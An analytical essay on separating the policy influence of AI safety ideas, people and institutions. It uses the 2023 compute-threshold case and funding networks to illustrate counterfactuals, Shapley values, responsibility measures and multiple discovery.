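# Separating the contributions of ideas, people and institutions to the influence of AI safety work

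## Ideas, people and institutions as routes of influence

AI safety is a field of research and advocacy that aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Since the mid-2010s its members have published papers, founded think tanks and taken jobs in governments and AI companies, and some of their proposals have since appeared in law. The proposals may sometimes have caused the laws, but a proposal usually reaches a government along with the people who favour it and the organisations that pay them. It takes some work to determine which of these influenced the law, or whether any of them did.

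In July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) mentioned 10^26 operations of training compute in *Frontier AI Regulation* as a possible threshold for deciding which AI models to regulate, but they declined to recommend any particular definition. On 19 September, Jeff Alstott suggested the same figure to a Senate subcommittee in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies* (Alstott, 2023). He had worked on technology policy at the White House before moving to the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation that has studied national security and domestic policy for some 75 years. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October, required companies to report to the government on models above the same threshold.

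That sequence fits several explanations, and the dates alone cannot show which is correct. White House drafters may have read the paper and liked the number. Alstott may have recommended it to former colleagues, who would have ignored the same recommendation from a stranger. Drafters may have considered the suggestion because it came from RAND. Or the figure may already have been circulating among specialists, so that all three documents recorded it and the order would have looked the same without the paper.

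### Training compute and FLOP

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Training adjusts the model's internal settings over and over until its outputs improve, which takes a vast amount of multiplication and addition. Engineers often measure training compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers stored in a form of scientific notation. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies to a model.

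FLOP is a number of operations, and it is easy to confuse with operations per second, which measures hardware speed. The executive order used both (Federal Register, 2023). Its reporting threshold was 10^26 total operations, integer or floating-point, for most models, and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for computing clusters. A cluster exactly at its threshold, running at full capacity, would need a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to bring a model to the 10^26 threshold. Real clusters run below their theoretical maximum and would take longer. Anderljung and colleagues put the price of that much computing at roughly $100 million or more, on 2023 estimates.

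Compute appeals to regulators because models trained with more of it tend to be more capable, and because developers can calculate it before training starts, which they cannot do for a dangerous ability that has yet to appear. But as algorithms improve, the same amount of compute produces a more capable model, so increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Compute thresholds are also useful for tracing influence because they are exact. A figure like 10^26 operations is easier to trace to a source than the word "safe" in an order, which the drafters could have taken from anywhere.

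### The three channels

A channel, in what follows, is a route by which AI safety work can affect an outcome. The candidates are ideas, people and institutions.

An idea has an effect of its own when its content changes what somebody does, regardless of who presents it. The compute threshold is a plausible example, because a government lawyer who had never met any of the paper's 24 authors could have read the appendix, followed the reasoning and copied the figure into a draft.

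A person has an effect when a decision would have gone differently with somebody else in the job. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Jason Matheny, then a senior White House official, brought in Benjamin Buchanan to help write the administration's AI policies. Buchanan came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that Matheny had founded, and later played a leading part in restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Junior staff may matter too. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) relayed a Politico report that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in key congressional offices. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a grantmaker that mainly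 distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Neither report shows that other people in these jobs would have chosen differently.

An institution has an effect when it enables people to do something they could not have done independently with the same ideas. CSET and its university, Georgetown, gave Buchanan a way to work in government. The US Intergovernmental Personnel Act lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities and think tanks. Under this arrangement, Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the government reimbursed the university each month. A freelance expert with the same views would have needed another route into government.

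RAND is the usual historical model for institutional influence. Over roughly fifteen years, RAND and researchers close to it developed terms such as deterrence and second-strike capability (the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack). In *AI Governance* (2026), the Technology Policy Institute credits that vocabulary with making nuclear governance possible. The institute was arguing for a new research body of about fourteen scholars, so it had reason to rate institutions highly. By this account, RAND contributed a set of ideas, which makes the institution's influence hard to separate from the influence of its ideas.

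### Why the channels travel together

People choose which ideas to promote, institutions choose which people to hire, and funders influence both choices. Matheny's career illustrates these connections. He directed IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, before leading CSET, and became president of RAND after working at the White House. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to launch CSET under his leadership. In October 2023 it gave RAND $10.5 million to spend at his discretion, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*. It gave a further $2.5 million on the same terms, and its *RAND Corporation Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research 2024* explains that it admired Matheny's earlier work and thought RAND was well placed to use the money. Because Open Philanthropy was backing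 both Matheny and RAND, the grant record could not show which of them was responsible for any success.

Alstott's path looks much the same. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023), a statement to another Senate subcommittee, Matheny listed IARPA, the White House science office and the National Security Council among his employers before RAND. Alstott had worked at all three. The 2023 paper also has ties to this network. Its acknowledgements include Luke Muehlhauser, who gave feedback and who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance. Two of its six leading authors had posts at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). GovAI says it produces research and guidance for governments and companies and runs fellowships for newcomers to the field. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its alumni in 2025 went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK AI Security Institute.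 A former fellow who takes a Senate job brings ideas, training and contacts to a senator's office.

These ties don't necessarily mean that money changed anyone's mind. Donors often back people who already agree with them, as the Washington Examiner concedes in an otherwise critical article. But separating the idea's influence from that of its supporters would require comparing cases where it arrived with well-placed people to cases where it arrived alone, and cases where it arrived alone are hard to find.

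Allan Dafoe, who then directed GovAI, estimated in *AI Governance* (2020) that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from things other than the written product: the competence researchers gain, their standing, their contacts, and the junior people they train and place. This is a guess from experience, and Dafoe was making a case for investing in the field. He also points out that aiming for good papers may still be the best way to get those other benefits. If so, the 80% and the 20% are not independent, because a funder who cut the papers would also lose much of the prestige and training.

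The history of nuclear weapons, which Dafoe uses as an analogy, similarly shows the influence of both ideas and people. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard foresee the need for global control. But when governments tried to negotiate such control three decades later, in 1945 and 1946, much depended on the individuals involved. According to Dafoe, the most serious plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, could not have existed without the technical brilliance of people like Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves almost scuttled it, and Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan at the United Nations, distorted it and argued for it poorly.

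### Outcomes, and three questions about credit

Anyone who claims influence also has to say what changed. It may be a legal text, such as the reporting rule in the 2023 order; a budget, such as the money and posts a government gives to an AI safety institute; a company practice, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release; or a belief that the public or its politicians come to hold. Legal texts are the easiest to study because they have dates and exact wording. Beliefs are the hardest because almost everyone has several sources for them.

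These outcomes can change independently. Frazier (2024), in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain*, found that worries originating with the AI safety community had spread among officials in the United States, Britain, the European Union and, to a lesser extent, Japan. Frazier saw no comparable effect on the companies, noting that an open letter calling for a moratorium had drawn headlines without slowing development, and that regulation did not seem to have changed the labs' long-term ambitions. In May 2024, the field would therefore have looked like a success judging only by politicians' statements, but a failure judging only by company plans.

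Outcomes also differ in how long they last. President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. But some tasks in a 2026 order resemble tasks in the old one, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The earlier work may have had a lasting effect on the agencies, or the two administrations may only have faced the same problem.

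People who argue about credit for the same outcome are often asking different questions. One is whether the work mattered at all. Another is how much it mattered, which can be measured by its counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without one named cause. That difference can be one of timing, as when a rule that would have come anyway comes two years earlier and so has two more years to work. In cases of overdetermination, two causes were each enough for the outcome, so removing either one alone would have changed nothing. A third question is who deserves praise, which is a judgement about effort, skill and motive as much as about causes. A researcher can deserve praise for a fine argument that changed nothing because a colleague was about to publish the same one, and a chance introduction at a conference can change a law without earning anyone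 praise.

The same confusion arises when people assign blame. In a hostile letter published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz demanded that RAND explain its role in drafting the executive order and objected to its ties with AI companies and their funders. Buchanan, facing similar criticism, told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. His reply addresses the charge of serving donors but leaves open how much difference his appointment made, since a scrupulous official can still make a very large difference. Credit that people volunteer is also incomplete evidence of influence. At the hearing where Alstott spoke, CSET's director, Dewey Murdick, attributed many of his ideas to CSET's analysis (Murdick, 2023, *Written testimony of Dr. Dewey Murdick*). We therefore know where he got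 them, but not whether the senators would have heard the same advice from somebody else.

### The dispute over how much AI safety work changed

People who think the field has achieved a lot tend to point to what it has built. Government safety institutes have more and better staff than they otherwise would. Independent evaluators such as METR, which tests what AI models can do, give outsiders some check on AI companies. Training programmes have moved talented people into the field, often for less pay than they could have earned elsewhere. Coefficient Giving (2025) claims to have "jumpstarted" AI safety and security as a field from 2015, seven years before ChatGPT.

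Sceptics answer that much of this would have happened anyway. Films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and *The Terminator* (1984) had made the idea of dangerous machines familiar long before the field existed. Once chatbots became startlingly good, governments had their own reasons to worry, and some of these, such as deepfake pornography and lost jobs, had little to do with theories about superintelligence. A firm that wants to sell a reliable product will pay for interpretability research, the study of a model's internal workings, whether or not anyone warns it about catastrophe. Sceptics add that institutes and trained staff are only means, and that a country can have a well-staffed institute without being any safer.

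The commercial argument has force for work done after 2022 but much less for work done in 2015, when there was no mass-market chatbot to make reliable and few customers to demand it. Early funding gave the field a head start, but that advantage may have been temporary. If companies and governments would have hired enough researchers to reach the same point within a year or two of ChatGPT's release, the early money had little lasting effect. The effect could be large if the early researchers trained the people whom everyone later hired and chose the problems those people worked on. Films are weak evidence either way. They may explain why voters find the danger easy to imagine, but the specific proposal for a reporting rule at 10^26 operations did not come from films.

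Other critics accept that the field had influence but think the influence was bad. They argue that early talk of superintelligence helped convince ambitious people that AI was the most important technology in the world, brought together some of the founders of DeepMind, and encouraged the founding of OpenAI. In their view, this made the race to build advanced AI start sooner and move faster. Some technical work is open to the same criticism. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and the method also made chatbots much easier to sell.

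Critics who say that the field started the AI race early are claiming that it had a large counterfactual effect. They have to show that without it, DeepMind or OpenAI, or something close to them, would not have appeared on much the same schedule. They cannot also claim that everything would have happened anyway, but they can hold the two views about different outcomes, for example that safety institutes would have been created regardless but OpenAI would not. Each claim then needs its own evidence, as does the defender's reply that earlier warnings were worth some acceleration.

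## Why credit cannot simply be divided between causes

To measure a counterfactual effect, an analyst has to imagine the world without one cause, and there can be several ways to remove it. Jeff Alstott, for example, suggested the figure of 10^26 operations to a Senate subcommittee. Removing his contribution could mean that he never went into AI policy, that another RAND researcher testified in his place, or that he testified but left the number out. The order could have been different in each case, so Alstott's effect has no definite size until the analyst chooses one.

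### What removing a channel means

We can make the choice explicit by specifying an intervention. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* describes a situation as a set of variables, each with an equation that gives its value from the values of the others. An intervention sets one variable directly and leaves the other equations unchanged, and those equations then give the consequences. For example, setting a variable such as "The witness mentions 10^26 operations" to "no" leaves Alstott's career, his contacts and anything he said to officials in private as they were, whereas setting "Alstott works on AI policy" to "no" removes all of them.

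Removing a person can therefore remove an institution or an idea as well. Without Jason Matheny, CSET might not exist, and Benjamin Buchanan could not have moved from there to the White House. Attributing that whole difference to Matheny would credit one person with an institution's work. Removing Alstott, by contrast, would not have removed the 10^26 figure, because Anderljung and colleagues had already published it in July.

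Credit is also hard to divide when a person or organisation could have been replaced. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) describes an organisation with one vacancy and several equally good applicants who have nothing else to do, where whoever gets the job will produce 100 units of benefit. All 100 units would be lost without the organisation, but none would be lost without any one applicant, since another would take the job. Real applicants differ, and the runner-up usually has to leave some other useful job, so a real person's effect is seldom exactly zero. But it may be much smaller than everything the person did in the post, because the likely replacement could have done much of it. Similarly, without CSET, Open Philanthropy would still have had $55 million, and might have spent it on a similar think tank with many of the same staff.

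One channel can also work through another. A think tank has a direct effect when an official reads its report and copies a proposal. It has a mediated effect when it trains a researcher, the mediator, who later joins the government and writes the rule. To isolate the direct effect, an analyst has to imagine the think tank gone but its former researcher still in the government job, even though the think tank may be the reason she got it. The total effect also includes what the think tank achieved through her. If Dafoe is right that most of the value of AI governance research lies in training, standing and contacts, an evaluation that held people fixed would miss most of what the research achieved.

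When a cause only brings an outcome forward, the size of its effect depends on when somebody measures it. The effect may be large in the first year and zero in the tenth. But even a short delay can prevent the outcome if the opportunity closes. If Executive Order 14110 had been delayed by fifteen months, Biden would no longer have been president to sign it. The length of delay to expect without a particular cause depends partly on how often different people arrive at the same idea independently.

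### A history in which AI safety never became a concern

An analyst who removes a larger cause from history has to invent more of what would have happened without it. For example, an analyst might imagine a history in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, who began warning about superintelligent AI in the early 2000s, never influenced the philosopher Nick Bostrom or the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI, and nobody outside science fiction took the danger seriously.

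In one possible history, DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never exist. Google, Microsoft and a few Chinese companies develop language models slowly and sell them to businesses as dull infrastructure. Few developers pay people to rate the models' answers, so the models stay blunt and unpredictable. The first model trained with as much compute as GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, appears only in 2025. By then advanced chips have become easier to make, and once companies notice that bigger models work better, investment rises sharply. By 2028 AI is almost as advanced as in the fastest real-world forecasts, and hardly anyone has worked on making it safe.

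This story is coherent, but it requires many assumptions. It holds only if nobody else founds a company like DeepMind, and if Google and Microsoft overlook the benefits of scale for years. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, eminent computer scientists who did come to worry about AI, must never start worrying. ASML, the Dutch company with a monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips, must also license its technology to Intel, Nvidia, TSMC and other firms during the pandemic, a step with no obvious connection to AI safety.

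Someone else could start from the same removal and conclude that the world of 2025 would look much the same, perhaps six months or a year behind. Philosophy students already discussed thinking machines, Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, and the futurists Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec were already predicting when computers would overtake people. On this view, Yudkowsky's introductions between founders and investors sped things up a little, and other people would have made similar ones. The field accelerates AI in both versions, but they differ on how much, and on whether anyone would have been working on safety when it mattered. No document could settle the disagreement, because it concerns twenty years of decisions that nobody made. Removing one number from one appendix in July 2023 is far more manageable, because it leaves less than four months to imagine.

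### Causes that interact

Even an analyst who knew exactly what would happen in every hypothetical scenario would have trouble dividing the credit. The geneticist Richard Lewontin gave an example in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006). If two men build a wall by laying bricks side by side, counting each man's bricks is a fair way to measure their contributions. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be silly to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks. Lewontin was criticising attempts to divide human traits between genes and environment, but his argument applies to any single event whose causes interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on whether another is present.

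Some joint causes can be divided because their effects add up. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), by the philosopher Elliott Sober, contrasts genes and environment with the forces on a particle. Gravity and electricity each exert a force of a definite size, so a physicist can work out how much each contributed to the particle's acceleration. The causes of policy influence seem to depend on each other instead, since a proposal does little if nobody takes it to the government, and a well-placed official does little without something to propose.

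Some invented numbers make the difficulty concrete. Suppose that the chance of a rule passing depends on which channels are present:

| Channels present | Chance that the rule passes |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Idea | 0.10 |
| People | 0.10 |
| Institution | 0.05 |
| Idea and people | 0.50 |
| Idea and institution | 0.20 |
| People and institution | 0.20 |
| All three | 0.80 |

Removing the idea from the full set lowers the chance from 0.80 to 0.20, an effect of 0.60. Removing the people does the same. Removing the institution lowers it to 0.50, an effect of 0.30. These effects sum to 1.50, nearly twice the 0.80 that all three channels produce together.

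The excess comes from counting the same cooperation more than once. On their own, the channels contribute 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05, or 0.25 altogether. The idea and the people add 0.30 as a pair beyond their separate contributions, and each of the other two pairs adds 0.05, for a total of 0.40 from pairs. The remaining 0.15 appears only when all three are present. Removing a channel eliminates the surplus from every combination it belongs to, so adding the three removal effects counts the 0.40 twice and the 0.15 three times, giving 0.25 + 0.80 + 0.45 = 1.50. Each effect correctly measures what would be lost without that channel, but the three cannot be added to get the total.

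Mediation changes the figures again. If the institution got the people into government, closing it would remove them too and leave only the idea, with a chance of 0.10. The institution's total effect would then be 0.70 instead of 0.30. This 0.70 has no unique division into a direct and a mediated part, because the split depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the institution first lowers the chance by 0.30, and then removing the people lowers it by another 0.40. In the reverse order, the people account for 0.60 and the institution for 0.10.

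Researchers often try to avoid these problems by comparing many cases. Suppose twenty governments lack the institution and have well-placed people, but only ten have heard of the idea. Their chances of passing the rule are 0.50 with the idea and 0.10 without it, so a statistical analysis would attribute the whole difference to the idea. In another twenty governments, all know the idea but only ten have the people. The chances are again 0.50 and 0.10, so the same analysis would attribute the whole difference to the people, even though the causes work the same way in both samples.

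Lewontin objected to the analysis of variance, the standard statistical method for this kind of comparison, for the same reason. Its results apply only to the population studied, because they depend on which genes and environments are common there. A trait can be entirely heritable in one population and still change completely after a simple change in the environment. Similarly, if every government in a sample had well-placed people, a study might find that they had no effect, but that finding would give a funder no reason to stop supporting them.

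### Shapley values

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a joint result that always adds up. Imagine the contributors arriving one at a time, and credit each with whatever it adds on arrival. Since the answer depends on the order, do this for every possible order and take the average. Three channels can arrive in six orders:

| Order of arrival | Idea adds | People add | Institution adds |
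|---|---|---|---|
| Idea, people, institution | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Idea, institution, people | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| People, idea, institution | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| People, institution, idea | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Institution, idea, people | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| Institution, people, idea | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.15 |

Every row sums to 0.80, so the averages do too. Splitting each surplus equally among the channels that produce it gives the same values. The idea gets its own 0.10, half of the 0.30 it creates with the people, half of the 0.05 it creates with the institution, and a third of the 0.15 that all three create together, for a total of 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.025 + 0.05 = 0.325.

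For n contributors, let v(S) be the result that a group S achieves by itself, and let |S| be the number of members in S. The Shapley value of contributor i is the sum, over every group S that does not contain i, of

|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. The formula is the only one with all four properties that Sempere lists. The shares add up to the total. Contributors who play the same role get the same share. A contributor who never makes a difference gets nothing. If a project has two parts, each contributor's share of the whole is the sum of its shares of the parts.

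The idea's Shapley value of 0.325 is its average contribution over six imagined orders of arrival, at most one of which can match what actually happened. Without the idea, the chance would fall by 0.60, not 0.325.

The formula also requires a result for every group that might have formed, and that result depends on what everyone outside the group is assumed to do. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) describes two self-driving cars that meet at a snowy junction and crash because neither brakes. If they had braked, the first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.6. Mu and Najib assume that a car outside the group does its best to prevent the crash. The first car's share of responsibility is then 0.64 and the second's is 0.24, because the first was better able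 to stop. The remaining 0.12 is the chance that both would have braked and crashed anyway. If removing a car instead meant taking it off the road, there could be no crash without both cars, and each would get one half. Similarly, the shares would differ depending on whether an absent funder is assumed to do nothing or to pay the rule's opponents.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Suppose two people independently propose the same rule to a government that would have adopted it from either of them. Removing one proposer changes nothing, so each has a counterfactual effect of zero, even though removing both would have prevented the rule. Shapley values handle this case more sensibly by averaging each proposer's contribution over both orders of arrival. Whoever arrives first adds everything and whoever arrives second adds nothing, so each gets half the credit. Sempere makes this point with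 Newton and Leibniz, who both invented calculus, and also applies it to harm. If ten people each release a copy of a dangerous AI model, and one release would have done all the damage, each can truthfully say that the other nine would have caused it anyway. Shapley values assign each of them a tenth of the responsibility.

Philosophers disagree about whether a person deciding what to do should consider the joint effect. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, Parfit (1984) held that people go wrong when they ignore the effects of what they do together. In *What We Together Do*, a rough draft, Parfit (1988) concluded that he had been mistaken and that nobody ever needs to appeal to such effects.

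Preemption is harder for Shapley values. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later if she had not thrown. The table of outcomes is the same as for the two proposers, because the bottle breaks if either or both of them throw. Shapley values depend only on that table, so they give Billy half the credit even though his rock never touched the bottle.

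Chockler and Halpern offer a different measure, the degree of responsibility. On their account, something can cause an outcome that didn't actually depend on it, provided the outcome would have depended on it under some change of circumstances. The degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of changes needed to create that dependence. Suzy's throw would have been decisive if Billy had not thrown, which is one change, so her degree is 1/2. Billy's degree is zero, but only if the model includes separate variables for whose rock hits the bottle. His rock didn't hit it, and with that fact held fixed, his throw could not have broken the bottle. A cruder model that included only the throws would give each child 1/2.

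The policy equivalent might be a drafter who copies a figure from a memo on Monday and receives an email with the same figure on Tuesday. The adviser who sent the email is in Billy's position, but only evidence about the steps between the messages and the draft, such as when the drafter read each message, can show this.

Degrees of responsibility need not sum to one, so they do not help divide a fixed amount of credit. When a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, five voters would have to switch before any remaining vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6 and the eleven degrees sum to almost 2. At 6–5, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1, which fits the common feeling that each supporter deserves more credit for a narrow win.

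Chockler and Halpern also define a degree of blame, which takes account of what people knew. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one rifle has live bullets and none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a responsibility of 1 and the others have none, yet each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. The same reasoning applies to praise. If ten donors each pick one of ten equally promising proposals and only one proposal becomes law, only the donor who picked it had an effect, but the other nine chose just as well.

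### INUS conditions

Policy advocates rarely claim that their work was enough to produce a law, or that the law could not have come about without it. The philosopher J. L. Mackie described the kind of cause they usually have in mind in *Causes and Conditions* (1965). Investigators may say that a short circuit caused a house fire, although other things could have started it, and the short circuit would have done nothing without flammable material nearby or with a working sprinkler. Mackie calls the short circuit an INUS condition, an "insufficient but necessary part of a condition which is itself unnecessary but sufficient". The fire occurs exactly when (A and X) or Y holds, where A is the short circuit, X is everything else it needed, and Y covers all the other ways a fire could start.

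A compute threshold in a law fits this pattern. A might be a published proposal, X an official who takes it up and a president willing to sign, and Y a serious accident that would have forced the government to act. The proposal mattered if A and X were both present and Y was not. Mackie's account breaks a vague claim of influence into several that an investigator can check, but it does not quantify any of them.

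For Mackie, "A caused the fire" usually also implies that no other sufficient condition was present. In cases of overdetermination another one is present, so neither of the two proposers would count as the cause of their rule. *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe* points out that overdetermination is also a problem for his later account in that book, which says that the effect would not have happened in the circumstances without the cause.

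Mackie allowed for a cause that belongs to every sufficient condition present. He imagined a cricket team whose wicket-keeper, the fielder behind the batter, is also a good batsman. After an injury he cannot bat, and his substitute drops a vital catch. Either misfortune would have lost the match, so neither was necessary for the defeat. The injury was necessary because it led to both. A funder may be in the same position. If two advisers independently persuade a government, it would still have been persuaded had either one been absent. But if one donor paid for both advisers and nobody else would have, the government would not have been persuaded without the donor.

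What people call the cause also depends on what they take for granted, which Mackie calls the causal field. People asked why the US government acted on AI in 2023 are likely to mention ChatGPT, but if they are asked why, given ChatGPT, it chose a threshold of 10^26 operations, they are likely to mention papers and advisers. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) similarly accounts for normality, since people tend to pick out whatever was unusual. Two analysts can agree about every event in 2023 and still name different causes, because each has treated the other's cause as background.

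### Should donors use Shapley values?

Effective altruists have argued about whether donors should judge projects by counterfactual effects or by Shapley values. Sempere argues for Shapley values with an example in which two donors, Alice and Bob, have $1,000 each. Project P needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of benefit. Projects Q and R need $1,000 each and produce 10 units each. If both donors give to P, each can claim a counterfactual effect of 15, because P would fail without either donation. If one funds Q and the other R, each can claim only 10. Donors who want the largest counterfactual effect may therefore both choose P, producing 15 units instead of 20. Shapley values give each donor credit for only 7.5 units from P, so they choose Q and R.

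*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* takes this further and presents the Shapley value as the "indisputably correct" way to think about counterfactual value when people cooperate. But choosing by Shapley value can lead to a worse outcome. Suppose Bob has already sent his $1,000 to P and can't get it back. Alice can now produce 15 units by completing P or 10 by funding Q, so she should complete P. If she compared her Shapley share of 7.5 with the 10 from Q, she would fund Q, producing 5 fewer units and wasting Bob's money.

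Parfit identified this error, which he called the share-of-the-total view, long before effective altruists took up the subject. In one of his examples, as Philosophy Now retells it, a hundred people will die unless you join three other rescuers, but you could go elsewhere and save fifty by yourself. Your equal share of the hundred is only 25, so on this view you should save the fifty, even though the hundred would then die. The view can also overstate your contribution. If four rescuers are enough and you join as a fifth, your share is 20 lives, even though the same hundred people would have been saved without you.

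Defenders of Shapley values reply that Alice has misapplied the method. Bob has already decided, so his decision should be treated as fixed, and with only one contributor left, the Shapley value equals the counterfactual effect. This gives the right answer, but it requires someone to judge whose decisions are still open. Large funders watch one another and adjust their budgets every year, so a commitment that looks final may partly be a response to what others are expected to do.

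A positive Shapley value is also not always a good reason to act when everyone is still deciding. Suppose three teams can each spend 2 units on an independent 50% chance of finding a solution worth 8 units. The expected gain after costs is 2 units with one team or with two, but only 1 with all three. The third team raises the chance of success from 75% to 87.5%, which is worth 1 unit and costs 2, so it should stay out. Yet with three teams, each has a Shapley value of about 0.33 after costs, so a team that acted whenever its value was positive would join. The teams would do better to agree on how many should try.

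Counterfactual estimates can also mislead when benefits come in lumps, as they often do in politics. Charity evaluators commonly assume that the next dollar will do about as much good as the last one. Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, compare this assumption to one an employer might make when hiring people to move a rock that takes two to lift. The first worker alone achieves nothing, so an employer who expected the same of the second would never hire anyone. In the example of the rule, paying for the idea alone adds 0.10 to the chance of success, and then paying for people adds 0.40. A funder who expected the second payment to add only as much as the first would underestimate its effect by a factor of four.

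Côté and Steuwer accept that Shapley values can divide credit between causes in principle, but they think the method needs far more information than anyone working on aid and development has. Dividing credit for influence on policy is no easier, because the analyst can observe the result of only one combination of causes and has to estimate the rest. If each cause can be present or absent, three channels have eight combinations and ten contributors have 1,024.

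### Who counts as a contributor

An analyst has to list the contributors before calculating their shares, and the choice of list affects the result. Sempere imagines an Indian state of 10 million people whose government vaccinates 30% of them, and a charity whose reminders raise this to 35%. If the government counts as one contributor, it splits the credit for the extra 500,000 vaccinations equally with the charity, which gets 250,000. But if the government consists of ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity becomes one of eleven contributors and gets about 45,000. Its cost per credited vaccination rises from $0.40 to $2.20, although it has done the same work.

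Contributors can exploit this by posing as several contributors. In *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) studied schemes that pay people for data used to train AI models. Suppose two providers are both necessary, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If one splits its data between two accounts and the model needs both halves, there are three necessary contributors with 1/3 each, and that provider collects 2/3. More generally, when one of n necessary contributors splits into k necessary parts, its share grows by a factor of nk/(n + k − 1). Burnat and Davidson proved that no payment scheme can follow Shapley values exactly and also prevent people from gaining by such splits. Lee and colleagues had described a similar trick, the "shell company attack", in *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025).

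This can happen in an account of policy influence without anyone cheating. In the example of the rule, "people" could mean outside researchers and government officials. Suppose the people channel works only when both groups are present, because the researchers need someone inside the government and the officials need expert advice. Listing the two groups separately gives four contributors instead of three and changes nothing else. The researchers and officials then get about 0.204 each, or 0.408 together, up from 0.325 when they were listed as one. The idea falls to 0.263 and the institution to 0.129, so people now have just over half of the credit.

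If either group alone would have been enough, the same split has the opposite effect. The researchers and officials then get about 0.121 each, or 0.242 together, and the idea's share rises to 0.388. The same people can therefore get 0.242, 0.325 or 0.408 of the 0.80, depending on how the analyst describes them.

Burnat and Davidson suggest grouping accounts that appear to belong together before calculating anyone's share. That can work for data when there is evidence of copying or common ownership. In AI policy, it is less clear who belongs together. Open Philanthropy funded both CSET and RAND, which could be a reason to treat the two as one contributor, but each hires its own staff and publishes its own research. Merging them produces different shares from listing them separately, and the Shapley formula provides no way to decide which is right.

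## What independent rediscovery says about an idea's importance

If an idea's first author had never worked on it, somebody else might have had the same idea a little later. In that case, the author's counterfactual effect was only to bring the idea forward, however influential it became. The author made a much larger difference if nobody else would have had the idea for fifty years. Nobody can observe this delay directly, so historians and sociologists study multiple discovery, in which two or more people reach the same idea without learning it from one another. If independent discoveries are common and come close together, the discoverers were probably replaceable.

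### How common multiple discovery is

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at roughly the same time. According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and doesn't depend on any single inventor. Robert Merton, a sociologist at Columbia University, collected 264 cases. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his bolder claim from 1961 that all discoveries are multiples in principle, so the ones that need explaining are those that only one person made. Other scientists, for example, later made many of Henry Cavendish's discoveries without knowing that he had made them.

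Merton's claim is hard to test, because a believer can always reply that somebody else would have made the discovery if the first person had not published it. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) also admitted that discoveries are inevitable only under conditions that nobody had identified well. Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many people tried and failed. A discovery that seems inevitable when ten teams are funded might not happen if a funder supports only one.

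The psychologist Dean Simonton, in *Abstracts 1-199*, a list of summaries of his own papers, explains multiples mainly by chance. Suppose many researchers each have a small, independent chance of making a discovery, and on average one of them succeeds. The number who succeed then follows a Poisson distribution. Nobody makes the discovery 37% of the time, one person does 37% of the time, and two or more people do, producing a multiple, 26% of the time. Simonton found that a Poisson distribution fitted the lists of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas very closely, and estimated that over a third of potential discoveries never happen. A long list of multiples is therefore weak evidence that any particular idea was bound to appear.

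Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, dispute the Poisson model. They studied 12,564 influential papers and found a long tail, meaning that some discoveries had far more discoverers than the model predicts. Merton's and Simonton's data had the same pattern. Researchers may crowd around some problems and neglect others, so that no single average applies to all problems.

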